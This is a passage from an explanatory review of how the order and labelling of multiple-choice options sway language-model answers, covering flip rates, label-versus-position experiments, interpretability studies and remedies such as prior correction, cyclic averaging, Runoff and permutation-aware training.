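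GPT-6 Luna's 27.7% seems to be almost entirely an effect of order, even though this model changed about one answer in six when Ok and colleagues simply repeated the prompt. Huang and colleagues state that it answered repeated requests identically. They also ran it with a method that sends exactly the same requests whatever the original order, and none of its answers changed on any of the five benchmarks. Some should have changed if the model had been as variable as it was for Ok and colleagues. The two groups may disagree because one read the model's answers from a one-letter reply and the other from probabilities.

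Huang and colleagues then varied the length of the list while keeping the questions the same. They started with the correct option and one wrong one, and added more wrong ones up to a total of 20. These are averages for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B on the bank messages and newsgroup posts:

| Number of options | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by one shuffle | 4.1% | 5.7% | 8.5% | 10.6% | 14.0% | 14.4% |
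| Wrong answers in the original order | 4.2% | 10.2% | 15.6% | 20.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% |

When the number of options rose from two to 20, flips became three and a half times as common, but errors became more than six times as common. A longer list seems to increase flips largely because it makes the choice harder. The comparison between benchmarks also fits this explanation, since all ten models flipped more often on MMLU-Pro, with ten options, than on the bank messages, with 20.

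Huang and colleagues measured how difficult each choice was by asking Qwen3-8B to rate each option separately, so that order could not affect the ratings. When the top-rated of 20 options got less than 80% of the probability, shuffling the options changed more than a third of the answers. When it got at least 99.9%, shuffling still changed 7%. The model's probability for its chosen option when it saw the whole list averaged 93% or more in every group, so it was little help in predicting whether shuffling would change an answer.

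Real lists can be much longer than the ones in this test. Huang and colleagues also ran an agent that operates a computer by choosing what to click from an average of 110 items. They don't report how often shuffling the items would change its choices, but in the test, errors and flips were both still rising at 20 options.

### Steady scores and unsteady answers

GPT-5.2's score changed by 3.6 points as the correct answer moved through the list, while GPT-6 Luna changed 27.7% of its answers after one shuffle of the options. These figures come from different models and benchmarks, but a single model could show both results.

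GPT-6 Luna is close to an example of this. On the MMLU questions that Ok and colleagues used, it flipped on about a third of the questions, partly by chance. But its answers were spread almost evenly across the four letters, with a pooled SD of 0.38 percentage points, so a study that looked only for a favoured letter would have found almost nothing.

The flip rate can't be lower than the placement range, so GPT-5.2's range of 3.6 points means its direct answer changed on at least 3.6% of questions. The actual share could be several times higher, but Li and colleagues don't report it.

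This also limits what their results show about reasoning. Written reasoning made most models' scores more even, but it may not have made individual answers much more stable, as Hanna and Feng's test of Llama-3.1-8B showed. For thinking models, the LSAT results are better evidence because they count changes question by question. They suggest that order rarely matters when a strong model has time to reason and the question is well within its ability.

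Strong models can also be steady without writing a long answer. Ok and colleagues asked gpt-5.6-terra for one-letter replies. Its answers differed between two calls on 6.7% of the questions when the option order changed and 6.2% when it stayed the same. They had also found no visible effect of order in gpt-6.1-sol. However, these were four-option MMLU questions, and Huang and colleagues saw the most flips on the harder questions of MMLU-Pro.

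Order has the most influence when the leading options are close, which may be true for the family choosing among four health plans. An exam question has one right answer, which a good model often knows, but two health plans can be almost equally suitable. If the assistant reasoned at length and one plan was clearly better, the complaint is probably wrong. If it answered quickly and the best plans were close, the order could easily have decided the answer.

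An answer that stays the same under some orders of the options may still change under others. Ok and colleagues tested small and medium-sized open models on every possible order of four options. Among the questions whose answers stayed the same through the four rotations, about one in ten had answers that changed under another set of four orders.

### Changes in the ranking of models

Option order can also change how models rank on a benchmark. In the 2023 figures from Zheng and colleagues, a different model scores highest for each placement of the correct answers. Llama-30B ranks first of six models when the correct answers are at A and last when they are at D. Falcon-40B-Instruct ranks last in the original order and first when the correct answers are at D.

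Putting every correct answer at D exaggerates the problem, because no real benchmark does this. Ok and colleagues came closer to normal practice by rotating the options of every question, which leaves the correct answers spread over several letters. Citing a 2024 study of leaderboards by Alzahrani and colleagues as evidence that reordering can change rankings, they measured how often this happens among open models with up to 72 billion parameters. On benchmarks with at least three options, 15.4% of the pairs of models switched order in at least one rotation. On a benchmark with all 41 of their models, that would be about 126 of the 820 pairs.

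These were single-pass answers, and the same models had an average placement range of 16.7 points. That is within the span of the 2023 results, although the models are newer. The improvement since 2023 is therefore far from universal, and comparisons of small open models on a single ordering warrant caution.

Reordering the options can change a model's accuracy by at most its flip rate, so one model can overtake another only if the gap between them is smaller than the sum of their flip rates. If both models change their answers on 2% of the questions, reordering can't reverse a lead of more than four points. If both change their answers on 38%, the average in Ok and colleagues' tests with four rotations, a lead must exceed 76 points to be safe, so this rule protects almost no leads.

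The eight thinking models in Ku's study kept the same ranking on the 1,037 questions after the shuffle, even though the top five were within 1.6 points of each other. On the newest LSAT, which has only 77 questions, the two smallest models swapped places. Kimi K2 Thinking got the perfect score that gave the study its title on this same test. It missed one question after the shuffle, but it also missed two in another run with the original order, so there is no reason to think its perfect score depended on the order of the options.

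## Is the model drawn to the letter, to the place, or to neither?

In an ordinary list, the first option is also option A. If a model chooses it too often, the cause could be the letter or the place, and none of the results so far separate the two. If the cause is the letter, "You picked the first option because it was first" is the wrong explanation, and the family with the health plans could solve the problem by listing the plans without letters.

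As a simplification, suppose the model gives each option a score with three parts, where $u$ depends on what the option says, $a$ on its label and $b$ on its position:

$$\text{score} = u_{\text{content}} + a_{\text{label}} + b_{\text{position}}.$$

Rotating the options moves each plan through all four places, which separates $u$ from the rest. But the first place still has the letter A in all 24 orderings, so $a$ and $b$ appear only as a sum. Separating them requires changing the labels. If the four plans are labeled C, A, D and B, in that order, a model drawn to the first place will answer C, and a model drawn to the letter A will recommend the second plan.

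### Taking the letters away

Zheng and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5-Turbo by shuffling the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and by removing the labels and having the model write out the text of its choice. They also tried other labels in their normal order. The table gives RStd in percentage points and accuracy in percent on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

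| Labels | RStd, MMLU | RStd, ARC | Accuracy, MMLU | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2 | 84.3 |
| A to D, shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9 | 80.3 |
| None | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7 | 84.9 |
| a, b, c, d | 6.8 | 2.1 | 67.0 | 83.1 |
| (A), (B), (C), (D) | 8.1 | 4.0 | 66.5 | 82.4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 65.8 | 82.3 |

Shuffling the labels makes each letter appear at every place in the list, so a preference for one place would spread over all the letters and lower RStd, which measures how much accuracy varies across letters. On MMLU, RStd fell only from 5.5 to 5.1 when the labels were shuffled, but fell to 1.0 when they were removed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model tends to choose certain letters whatever options they stand for, which they call token bias, and that this is a main cause of the order effect.

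Both tests have confounds. A list labelled B, D, A, C is odd, and accuracy on MMLU dropped by more than three points, so some of the 5.1 may reflect trouble with the format. Removing the labels changes the task, because the model has to copy out a phrase instead of naming a letter. For open models, Zheng and colleagues compared the length-adjusted probabilities of the options' full texts, which usually lowered accuracy.

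Other models fit the conclusion less well. Removing the labels left little bias in Llama-13B but a lot in Llama-30B and Falcon-40B. In Llama-2-70B, it slightly increased the bias on MMLU and ARC. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the letter and position biases may have counteracted each other, so that removing the letters exposed the position bias.

### A preference that survived new labels

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with newer models. The questions come from an exam for candidates to Ukraine's appeal courts. The models saw the four options but not the question, because Ovcharov mainly wanted to know whether they could recognise the right answer without it.

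A model that always answers D will look as if it has this ability whenever D happens to be correct. Ovcharov therefore took 400 questions and put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn, keeping the other three in the same relative order. Suppose a model ignores what the options say and picks position $j$ with probability $q_j$. It is then right with probability $q_j$ when the correct option is at $j$, so

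$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} P(\text{correct} \mid \text{correct option at } j) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j = 1.$$

The average accuracy is then exactly 25%, however lopsided the preference. Anything beyond chance above 25% must come from the content of the options.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% with the correct option first and 65.0% with it last. Its average was 35.7%, so it was recognising some of the answers despite a strong preference for the end of the list. GPT-5.6 averaged 50.2%, and its accuracy varied by only 8.5 points between positions. Amazon's Nova Pro varied by 18 points and averaged 27.1%, which is close to guessing.

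This part of the design doesn't separate letter from place, since the first option was always A. To separate them, Ovcharov replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic ones and then with digits. Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. Its rate for the last option varied more, at 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% respectively. Ovcharov calls the bias "positional first and token-dependent second".

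The two studies partly disagree about what the same observation means. Zheng and colleagues also found that using lower-case letters or digits made little difference, and they counted this as confirming token bias. Ovcharov argues that a preference for particular tokens should change when the tokens do. Ovcharov's reading is more natural, although RStd measures only the size of a preference and could stay the same even if the favoured position changed.

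But Ovcharov's new labels can't settle the matter either, because they kept their natural order. The digit 1 comes first in its series, just as A does, so a model that avoids whichever label normally comes first would behave exactly like one that avoids the first position. Shuffling the labels would distinguish the two.

Hiding the question may matter too. Without it, a model has little basis for choosing an answer, so its guessing habits show up strongly, and these may differ from its habits when it can see the question. The models also differ. Zheng and colleagues ran their shuffled-label test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, while Ovcharov's conclusion is based on Sonnet 4.6 and Nova Pro, since GPT-5.6 showed almost no preference.

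Ovcharov also recorded which positions 19 models chose on about 8,000 of the exam questions, again with the question hidden. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time, but 14 of the models chose A at most 17% of the time, although it was the correct answer to 29% of the questions. Li and colleagues, whose models saw the questions, generally found that accuracy was highest when the correct answer came first. So a model whose answers are influenced by option order doesn't necessarily favour the first option.

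### Close calls

A preference for a letter or a place can decide an answer only if the options are otherwise close. For example, if being first adds half a point to the score above, it changes the choice only when the best two options are otherwise within half a point of each other. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka proposed this explanation in 2023, conjecturing that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options, and that a positional preference, which may differ from question to question, then decides between them.

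Their evidence was indirect, because they had no measure of the models' confidence. They asked GPT-4 and InstructGPT whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions that order affected. This means little without the same figure for the other questions, since a model might answer yes for almost any question.

In a more informative test, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had each model rank the options, then showed it only its top two. On everyday-knowledge questions with five options, GPT-4 was right 84.2% of the time when shown its top two and 84.3% when shown all five. The top two included the correct option in 95.1% of cases, so most of the errors were wrong choices between those two. They take this as evidence of positional bias, but a model that preferred the wrong option regardless of its position would give the same result.

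The placement of those two candidates is better evidence. With five options, GPT-4 was most likely to choose its favourite when that option was at A and the runner-up was at E. For InstructGPT, the best placement was the reverse. Using only GPT-4's best placement and its reverse, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reproduced 63% of the gap between the model's best and worst orders. Putting the two candidates next to each other weakened the effect in both models.

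Ok and colleagues could test the conjecture more directly, because their 41 open models provide probabilities. They measured the gap between the two most probable options in the original order. In a pair of questions where only one flips, that one has the smaller gap about 85% of the time (the median over models and benchmarks). The gap predicted flips even when they left out every question that a model answered correctly in any ordering, so it isn't simply a sign that a question is easy. They leave open whether uncertainty causes the flips.

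They also found that the answers to flipping questions leaned towards the letters the model had favoured on a separate sample of questions. This fits the other half of the conjecture, though each letter still kept the same place in these tests.

The gap has a weakness as a measure of uncertainty, because it comes from a list in one particular order, and any preference for a letter or place has already affected it. The separate ratings that Huang and colleagues collected from Qwen3-8B don't have this problem. Each rating came from a yes-or-no question about one option $o$, and they turned the replies into probabilities by comparing the odds of a yes:

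$$\pi(o) = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid o)/P(\text{no} \mid o)}{\sum_{o'} P(\text{yes} \mid o')/P(\text{no} \mid o')}.$$

On questions with 20 options, flips became steadily rarer as the highest value of $\pi$ rose:

| Highest probability when rated separately | Answers changed by a shuffle |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | over a third |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.9 to 0.999 | about 17% |
| 0.999 and above | 7% |

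This is the clearest support for the conjecture so far. It also helps explain why longer lists lead to more flips. The highest rating was below 0.9 on 7% of the questions when there were two options, and on 24% when there were 20.

The probabilities the model gives when it sees the whole list barely reflect this uncertainty. They rise only from 93% in the least certain group to 99.5% in the most certain one. The gap that Ok and colleagues used may still rank questions by stability, even if the probabilities themselves are far too high.

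The 7% in the bottom row is harder to explain by uncertainty alone. Part of the reason may be that separate ratings measure uncertainty imperfectly. Across five benchmarks and two models, picking the top-rated option was 63.3% accurate on average, compared with about 68% when the prompt contained the whole list. A model may seem certain about an option only because the prompt didn't include a strong alternative.

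### Moving only the rejected options

When a shuffle changed an answer, at least one of the two answers was nearly always among the three options that the model had rated highest. Huang and colleagues tested whether only the order of those three matters, using two restricted shuffles of the 20 options. In one, they rearranged the top three among their existing places and left the other 17 alone. In the other, they rearranged the 17 and kept the top three in their original places with their original letters.

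| Options shuffled | Answers changed, Qwen3-8B | Answers changed, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Top three only | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| Other 17 only | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| All 20 | 17.8% | 11.0% |

Reordering the options that the model had all but ruled out changed about as many answers as reordering the serious candidates. This held both for questions where the highest separate rating was at least 0.9 and for less certain ones. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because neither of these two models changed any answers under a method that sent them the same prompts regardless of the original order.

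A fixed preference for a letter or a place can't explain the middle row, because the leading candidates kept their letters and places. The three-part score fails here because the value a model gives to an option's content seems to depend on which options surround it. One possible cause is the attention mask, since shuffling the rejected options changes the text before each candidate, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

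Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found a similar result in 2023. When they fixed GPT-4's top two options in neighbouring places and reordered only the others, about 23% of the original gap on the everyday-knowledge questions remained.

So moving two plans the assistant would never recommend to the family could change its choice between the other two. The order would then have decided the recommendation, but not because the chosen plan was listed first. The restricted shuffles used lists of 20 options, however, and the effect may be smaller with four.

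### From content to letter, inside the network

Some researchers have looked inside models to see how a model gets from an option's text to its letter. A model works in layers, and at each layer every token has a long list of numbers. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's numbers into another's. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's numbers into probabilities for the next token. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts with different answers, copy some of the numbers from the first run into the second, and see whether the second run's answer changes to match the first's.

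Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, used this method on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and more than 5,000 attention heads. They studied MMLU topics that the model did well on. Just 32 heads and 13 other components supplied 80% of the direct push towards the correct letter. The process seems to go like this:

1. "Content gatherer" heads bring information from the text of the correct option to the final token.
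2. "Correct letter" heads use that information to find the option's label.
3. They copy the letter to the output, which raises its probability, and later heads seem to amplify it.

Lieberum and colleagues didn't verify every link, but the causal mask gives some support to their general account. A label comes before the text of its option and can't draw on anything after it, so the numbers computed at the letter B contain no information about the text of option B. The correct letter heads nevertheless attend to the labels rather than the texts. Probably the model has already selected an option by then, and the heads are retrieving its letter.

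Lieberum and colleagues changed the labels to test how these heads identify the right one. If the heads relied only on an item's place in the list, they would work equally well with any letters. With random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the part of the heads' activity that marks an item's place had only a third to a half of its usual effect. With digits it had almost no effect, and Chinchilla did badly at the task. So the heads seem to use both an item's place and its familiar letter. This might be one reason why behavioural tests have such mixed results on which of the two matters.

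They also found "single letter" heads, which attend mostly to one letter whichever answer is correct. These heads could plausibly cause a preference for that letter, but the study didn't test whether they do.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied three smaller open models by moving the correct option from one letter to another. Their questions ranged from "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" to harder benchmarks. In Olmo 7B Instruct, copying the final token's activations at layer 24 of 32 from one version of a question to the other was enough to switch the answer, and a single attention head accounted for this. The next few layers mostly strengthened a choice the model had already made.

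With the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues then kept the correct option in the same place and changed only the labels, from letters to digits. Layer 29 was again the important one, rather than layer 24. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's place and layer 29 the label at that place, which would make these separate steps in this model.

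Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) argue in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that a model first selects an option by its content and then binds that option to a letter. They trained simple classifiers (probes) to read the winning option from the internal numbers of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. The probes could already do this at the line break after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer". They then shuffled the labels but left the texts where they were. At the line break, the probes could still identify the place of the winning text but not its new letter. The letter became readable only in the late layers, just before the model had to produce it.

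The evidence that the model decides early is weaker than this suggests. When Wong and colleagues copied the signal at the line break from one run to another, the output hardly changed. Copying had a strong effect only at the last token before the answer. So information about the winner is present early, but they haven't shown that the model's final choice depends on it in that form.

If the account is right, order could affect an answer at two points. An option's position and the options around it could influence the decision, and a preference for certain letters could interfere with the binding. That would be consistent with both Zheng and colleagues' token bias and Huang and colleagues' restricted shuffles. But Wiegreffe and colleagues analysed only correct answers, and Wong and colleagues didn't examine position bias, so neither study shows where a biased answer goes wrong. The most direct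 evidence that Wiegreffe and colleagues cite is from GPT-2, a much older model that tends to answer A. Li and Gao found in 2024 that changing a single vector of its weights substantially reduced that tendency.

All of these experiments also end with the model producing a letter. An assistant that recommends a health plan by name may not need the binding step, and Wong and colleagues caution that models may work differently when they write out an explanation or the text of an answer. If the family's list has no letters, a preference for A can't have decided the recommendation, but each plan's place in the list and the plans around it still could have.

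## How can an answer be made independent of option order, and at what cost?

Removing the letters that label the options corrects only a bias toward particular letters. Most stronger remedies require extra calls to the model or access to its weights. None ensures that the answer is correct, though some guarantee the same answer in every order.

### Remedies that need one call

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to avoid bias. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo that the options had been randomly shuffled and that it should consider them without bias, but its RStd rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC-Challenge. They tested one wording on one model from 2023, so a newer model might respond better, but the family choosing a health plan has no good reason to rely on such an instruction.

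Software can make the answer fully independent of the original order by sorting the options alphabetically before a single model call. The model then receives the same prompt however the user arranged the list. But the alphabetically first plan always comes first, so a preference for the first position still affects the recommendation, and reshuffling the user's list would no longer reveal that preference.

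### Dividing out the preference

Zheng and colleagues tried to remove the preference itself with a method called PriDe. They treat the probability that a model gives to a letter as the product of a prior, which is the model's preference for that letter whatever it stands for, and a belief about the option:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{belief}}(\text{option at that letter}).$$

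Since A always comes first in these lists, the prior also includes any preference for the first place.

Take two options, x and y. Suppose the prior is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the model's belief is 0.45 for x and 0.55 for y. It should choose y, but it answers A in both orders:

| Order | Prior × belief at A | Prior × belief at B | Observed A | Observed B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 | 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 | 0.551 | 0.449 | A (x) |
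| y, x | 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 | 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 | 0.647 | 0.353 | A (y) |

The observed probabilities are the two products rescaled to add up to 1. Dividing them by the prior recovers the belief. With x first, A gets 0.551/0.6 = 0.92 and B gets 0.449/0.4 = 1.12, so the answer is y. With y first, A gets 0.647/0.6 = 1.08 and B gets 0.353/0.4 = 0.88, so the answer is y again.

The software has only the observed probabilities, so it must estimate the prior from them. Over a full set of rotations, each option appears once at each letter. The beliefs therefore contribute equally to each letter's geometric mean, and any difference between the letters comes from the prior. In the example, the mean for A is $\sqrt{0.551 \times 0.647} = 0.597$ and the mean for B is $\sqrt{0.449 \times 0.353} = 0.398$. Their ratio is 3 to 2, the same as 0.6 to 0.4.

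Rotating the options in every four-option question would take four calls per question. PriDe instead rotates about 5% of the questions, averages their priors and applies the average to the rest, which takes 1.15 calls per question. It needs the model's answer probabilities but no answer key. GPT-3.5-Turbo didn't return probabilities, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them by sampling 100 answers.

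Using one prior for every question can make an answer depend on option order when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose the model has no letter preference on some other question, and again assigns 0.45 to x and 0.55 to y. Without the correction, it chooses y in both orders. If the software still divides A's probability by 0.6 and B's by 0.4, y wins when it is at B. But when y is at A, it gets 0.55/0.6 = 0.92 and x gets 0.45/0.4 = 1.13, so the answer changes to x.

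Ok and colleagues found that with PriDe, some questions stopped flipping and slightly fewer started, so the flip rate hardly changed. They didn't establish how much of this came from preferences that differ between questions and how much from errors in estimating the prior.

PriDe also assumes that, once the prior is removed, the probability a model gives each answer doesn't depend on the order of the options. The restricted shuffles by Huang and colleagues contradict this, because moving options with very low probability changed the model's choice among the others. Using the prior in a different subject area from the one where it was estimated seems less serious. When Zheng and colleagues did this, the prior still reduced the bias, though accuracy could drop if the subjects were very different.

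### Asking in several orders

The reversal product takes two calls, one with the options in a given order and one with that order reversed. It multiplies the two probabilities that each option received and picks the option with the largest product. In the example above, x gets 0.551 × 0.353 = 0.19 and y gets 0.449 × 0.647 = 0.29. With only two options there are no other orders, so the answer can't depend on which came first.

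With four options, reversal swaps A with D and B with C. Across the two orders, an option at either end gets the model's preferences for A and D combined, while an option in the middle gets those for B and C. If the preference falls in equal steps from A to D, the two sums are equal and the preference cancels out. If the model prefers both ends to the middle, the preference remains. Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial preferences of both kinds to models' scores. On average, about half of the models' own letter preferences, measured by standard deviation, remained after reversal.

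In cyclic averaging, the software asks the model the question once for each rotation of the options and averages each option's log probabilities, which cancels out any fixed preference for a letter or position. If a service doesn't return probabilities, the software can instead count how often the model picks each option, as Hanna and Feng did.

The result of averaging over rotations can still depend on the original order. Rotation keeps the options in the same cyclic order, so the second health plan always comes straight after the first, except when the first plan is at the end of the list. The 24 orderings of four plans form six sets of rotations, and the original order determines which set is used. If the model's assessment of a plan depends on the plans next to it, the six averages can differ. When Huang and colleagues used cyclic averaging with two open models, shuffling the options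 still changed 9.3% of the answers, compared with 18.6% when the models were given only one order.

Huang and colleagues designed a method called Runoff to remove the remaining dependence:

1. The model judges each option separately with a yes-or-no question.
2. The software keeps the best-rated options as finalists. It takes at least three, and enough to hold 99% of the total probability.
3. It ranks the finalists by rating, shows the model this shorter list in every rotation, and averages the results.

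These steps do not use the original order, so the model receives the same prompts however the user arranged the list. The answer can change only if the model responds differently to identical prompts.

With $K$ options and $m$ finalists, Runoff takes $K + m$ calls, more than cyclic averaging, but its prompts are much shorter. For 20 options and four finalists, the prompts contain 20 + 4 × 4 = 36 options in total, compared with 20 × 20 = 400 for cyclic averaging. On open models, the software can combine the calls in each stage into one pass. Qwen3-8B then took 77 milliseconds per bank message with Runoff and 308 with cyclic averaging. On lists of three to six options, Runoff was slightly slower (77 milliseconds compared with 67).

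The table shows the number of calls if each runs separately:

| Method | Calls, 4 options | Calls, 20 options | Independent of order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting the options | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Prior correction | 1.15 | 1.95 | No |
| Reversal product | 2 | 2 | Only with two options |
| Cyclic averaging | 4 | 20 | Only with two options |
| Runoff | 7 or 8 | about 24 | Yes |
| Averaging over all orderings | 24 | 2.4 billion billion | Yes |

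These are Huang and colleagues' results, averaged over their five benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, cyclic | Accuracy, Runoff | Changed by a shuffle, one order | Changed, cyclic | Changed, Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 66.8 | 65.8 | 22.8 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 73.0 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 14.4 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Jev 1.13 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
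| Mercury Decide | 76.7 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 75.4 | 77.2 | 77.0 | 13.2 | 6.6 | 0.0 |

The flips that remain for Jev and Mercury Decide aren't order effects, because these two services can return different probabilities for identical requests.

Runoff's main weakness is questions that require reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 12B scored 57.0% with Runoff and 60.1% with cyclic averaging. A model that judges an option without seeing the alternatives may dismiss the right one, and the later steps can't restore it. Huang and colleagues say that Runoff falls behind only on reasoning questions, but Gemma also scored three points lower on the bank messages (81.3% compared with 84.3%). That difference is nine questions out of 300 and may be due to chance.

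An option like "all of the above" is especially hard to judge without seeing the others. When Hanna and Feng had models score each option separately from 0 to 100, accuracy on questions with such an option was 12 to 23 points lower than when the models saw the whole list. Ties were also a problem because three of the four models nearly always gave multiples of five. On 21.2% of the MMLU questions, whether Llama-3.1-8B's answer was right depended on the tie-breaking rule. Runoff compares probabilities, so it should produce far fewer ties, but it could still eliminate "all of the above" in the first round.

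### Stable answers can be wrong

Ok and colleagues compared prior correction with the reversal product on the same questions, using open models and benchmarks with at least three options. They applied each method to every rotation of the options and measured how much the corrected answers still varied. The changes in flip rate and skew below are geometric averages, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

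| Method | Change in flip rate | Change in skew | Placement range | Change in accuracy | Change in stable-wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 16.7 | | |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe made the changing answers less lopsided, but about as many answers still changed. Only the reversal product made answers more stable, although the two methods look similar on placement range alone. With the reversal product, the share of model pairs that switched rank between rotations also fell from 15.4% to 10.6%, while with PriDe it stayed at 15.4%.

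The answers that became stable were often wrong. With the reversal product, the share of questions that models got wrong in the same way under every rotation rose by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. Accuracy and consistent errors can both rise because both increases come from questions whose answers used to change with option order. In about nine out of ten of the new consistent errors, the model settled on the option it had already chosen most often.

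Combining answers across option orders helps when the model favours the right answer but sometimes picks another because of its letter or position. If the model favours a wrong answer, combining orders removes the cases where it was right by luck. A lower flip rate is therefore not evidence of better answers unless accuracy also rises.

### Letting the model write

Many studies of option order read a model's answer from its first-token probabilities, which may not match the answer a user would read. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, told four chat models to reply with a single letter, then compared the most probable letter with the answer in the full reply. They also shuffled the options repeatedly and measured how much the answers to each question varied, in bits of entropy. A question whose answer never changes scores 0, and one whose answers split three to one scores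 0.81.

| Model | First token and written answer disagree | Variation, first token | Variation, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

For three of the models, much of the variation in the first token did not appear in the written answer. In the two models whose first token and written answer disagreed most, the written answers were also less biased towards particular letters than first-token answers corrected with PriDe. Reading the full reply made no difference for Mistral-7B, which usually began with its chosen letter as instructed. The written answers of all four models still changed with the order, so reading the full reply measures the effect better but does not remove it.

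Having a model write out its reasoning before it answers has mixed results. The thinking models Ku tested gave steady answers on the law-school test, but prompting an ordinary model to reason is less reliable. When Hanna and Feng did this on MMLU, GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate fell from 20.3% to 13.1% and its accuracy rose by 7.3 points, but Qwen2.5-7B's flip rate rose by 2.5 points.

Hanna and Feng also had models write an answer before seeing the options, then used a second call to match that answer to an option. This lowered GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate by 7.6 points without a clear change in accuracy. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 5.8 points and did not make its answers steadier. When software instead matched the answer to an option by text similarity, order could not affect the result, but accuracy fell sharply. The method also needs a question that makes sense without its options, and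 the family can't ask which plan is best without showing the plans.

### Training for consistency

Developers can shuffle the options during training so that the model has no fixed order to learn. *Maya a1* reports a test of this on Laya, the small decision model that did worst in Huang and colleagues' comparison. Before the extra training, reordering the options changed Laya's answer on 25.8% of questions. Training on 2,818 further questions without shuffling reduced this to 11.4%, and training on the same questions with shuffling reduced it to 7.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra training itself, which also raised accuracy from 69% to about 86% with or without shuffling. One language model wrote both the training and the test questions, so the gains may be smaller on questions from real users.

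Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, reward consistency directly. In GRPO, a common training method, the model answers a prompt several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If a model is always right when a question's options are in one order and always wrong when they are in another, all the answers within each group get about the same reward, so the model learns almost nothing from either order under ordinary GRPO. The permutation-aware version pools the answers from five orders (the four rotations and the reverse of the original), so the right answers score above the average and the wrong ones below it.

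An answer earns one point if it is correct and loses one if it is wrong. It earns another point if it matches the most common choice in the pool and loses one if it doesn't. Small adjustments for length and format make little difference. When the most common choice is wrong, the rewards for correctness and consistency cancel out, so a correct answer scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the common wrong answer scores −1 + 1 = 0.

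Permutation-aware GRPO still improved consistency and accuracy overall. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3-8B gave its most common answer in 48.2% of the 24 orderings before training, 63.2% after ordinary GRPO and 72.4% after the permutation-aware version. Its accuracy was 32.5%, 40.4% and 42.3% respectively. For the larger Qwen3-32B, ordinary GRPO produced nearly all of the gain in consistency, raising it from 59.9% to 74.3%, compared with 75.1% for the permutation-aware version.

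Permutation-aware training didn't teach the models to ignore labels in general. After the training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.3% on ARC-Challenge with the letters in their usual order, but 80.7% when Zheng, Yuan and colleagues rotated the letters and left the options in place.

### Reading the options as a set

Changing how the model processes the list can remove the order effect entirely. McIlroy-Young and colleagues restart the position numbers at the beginning of each option, so every option starts at the same position. They also prevent the tokens in one option from attending to any other option. Text after the list can still attend to all of them.

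In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) explain why the second change matters in their similar design. Suppose one statement calls Paris great and another calls London awful. If the two statements share position numbers and their tokens can mix freely, "great" and "awful" occupy the same position. Swapping the two words then leaves the model's output unchanged, even though it reverses which city the writer likes. Preventing tokens from mixing between statements preserves the link between each city and its description.

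This separation can reduce accuracy, because the model can't compare the options while it reads them and the format is unlike anything it saw in training. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that the loss was usually no larger than the variation in accuracy that reordering causes in an unmodified model. Brown and McIlroy (2025) warn in *Order Independence With Finetuning* that the format can lower performance, but they report that training on it significantly improves accuracy.

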